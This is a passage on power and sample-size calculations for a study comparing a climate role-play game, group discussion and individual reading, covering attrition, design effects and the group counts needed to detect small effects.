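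Some people won't answer the questionnaire three months later. If one in five don't, each group of 10 yields 8 answers and the design effect falls to 1.7. The researchers would then need to recruit about 37 groups for each group arm and 219 readers, or nearly 960 people in total.

The true difference could also be smaller than 0.3. The knowledge gains from World Climate were about 0.3, but the difference between two decent ways of teaching the same material is probably smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 75 groups in each group-based arm.

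One class of 12 is much too small to settle the question, because the margin of error on its average gain would be about ±0.6 standard deviations of the individual gains. But 33 teachers could complete both group arms in two afternoons each if every teacher ran one game and one discussion, used the same plan and questionnaire, and assigned students at random.
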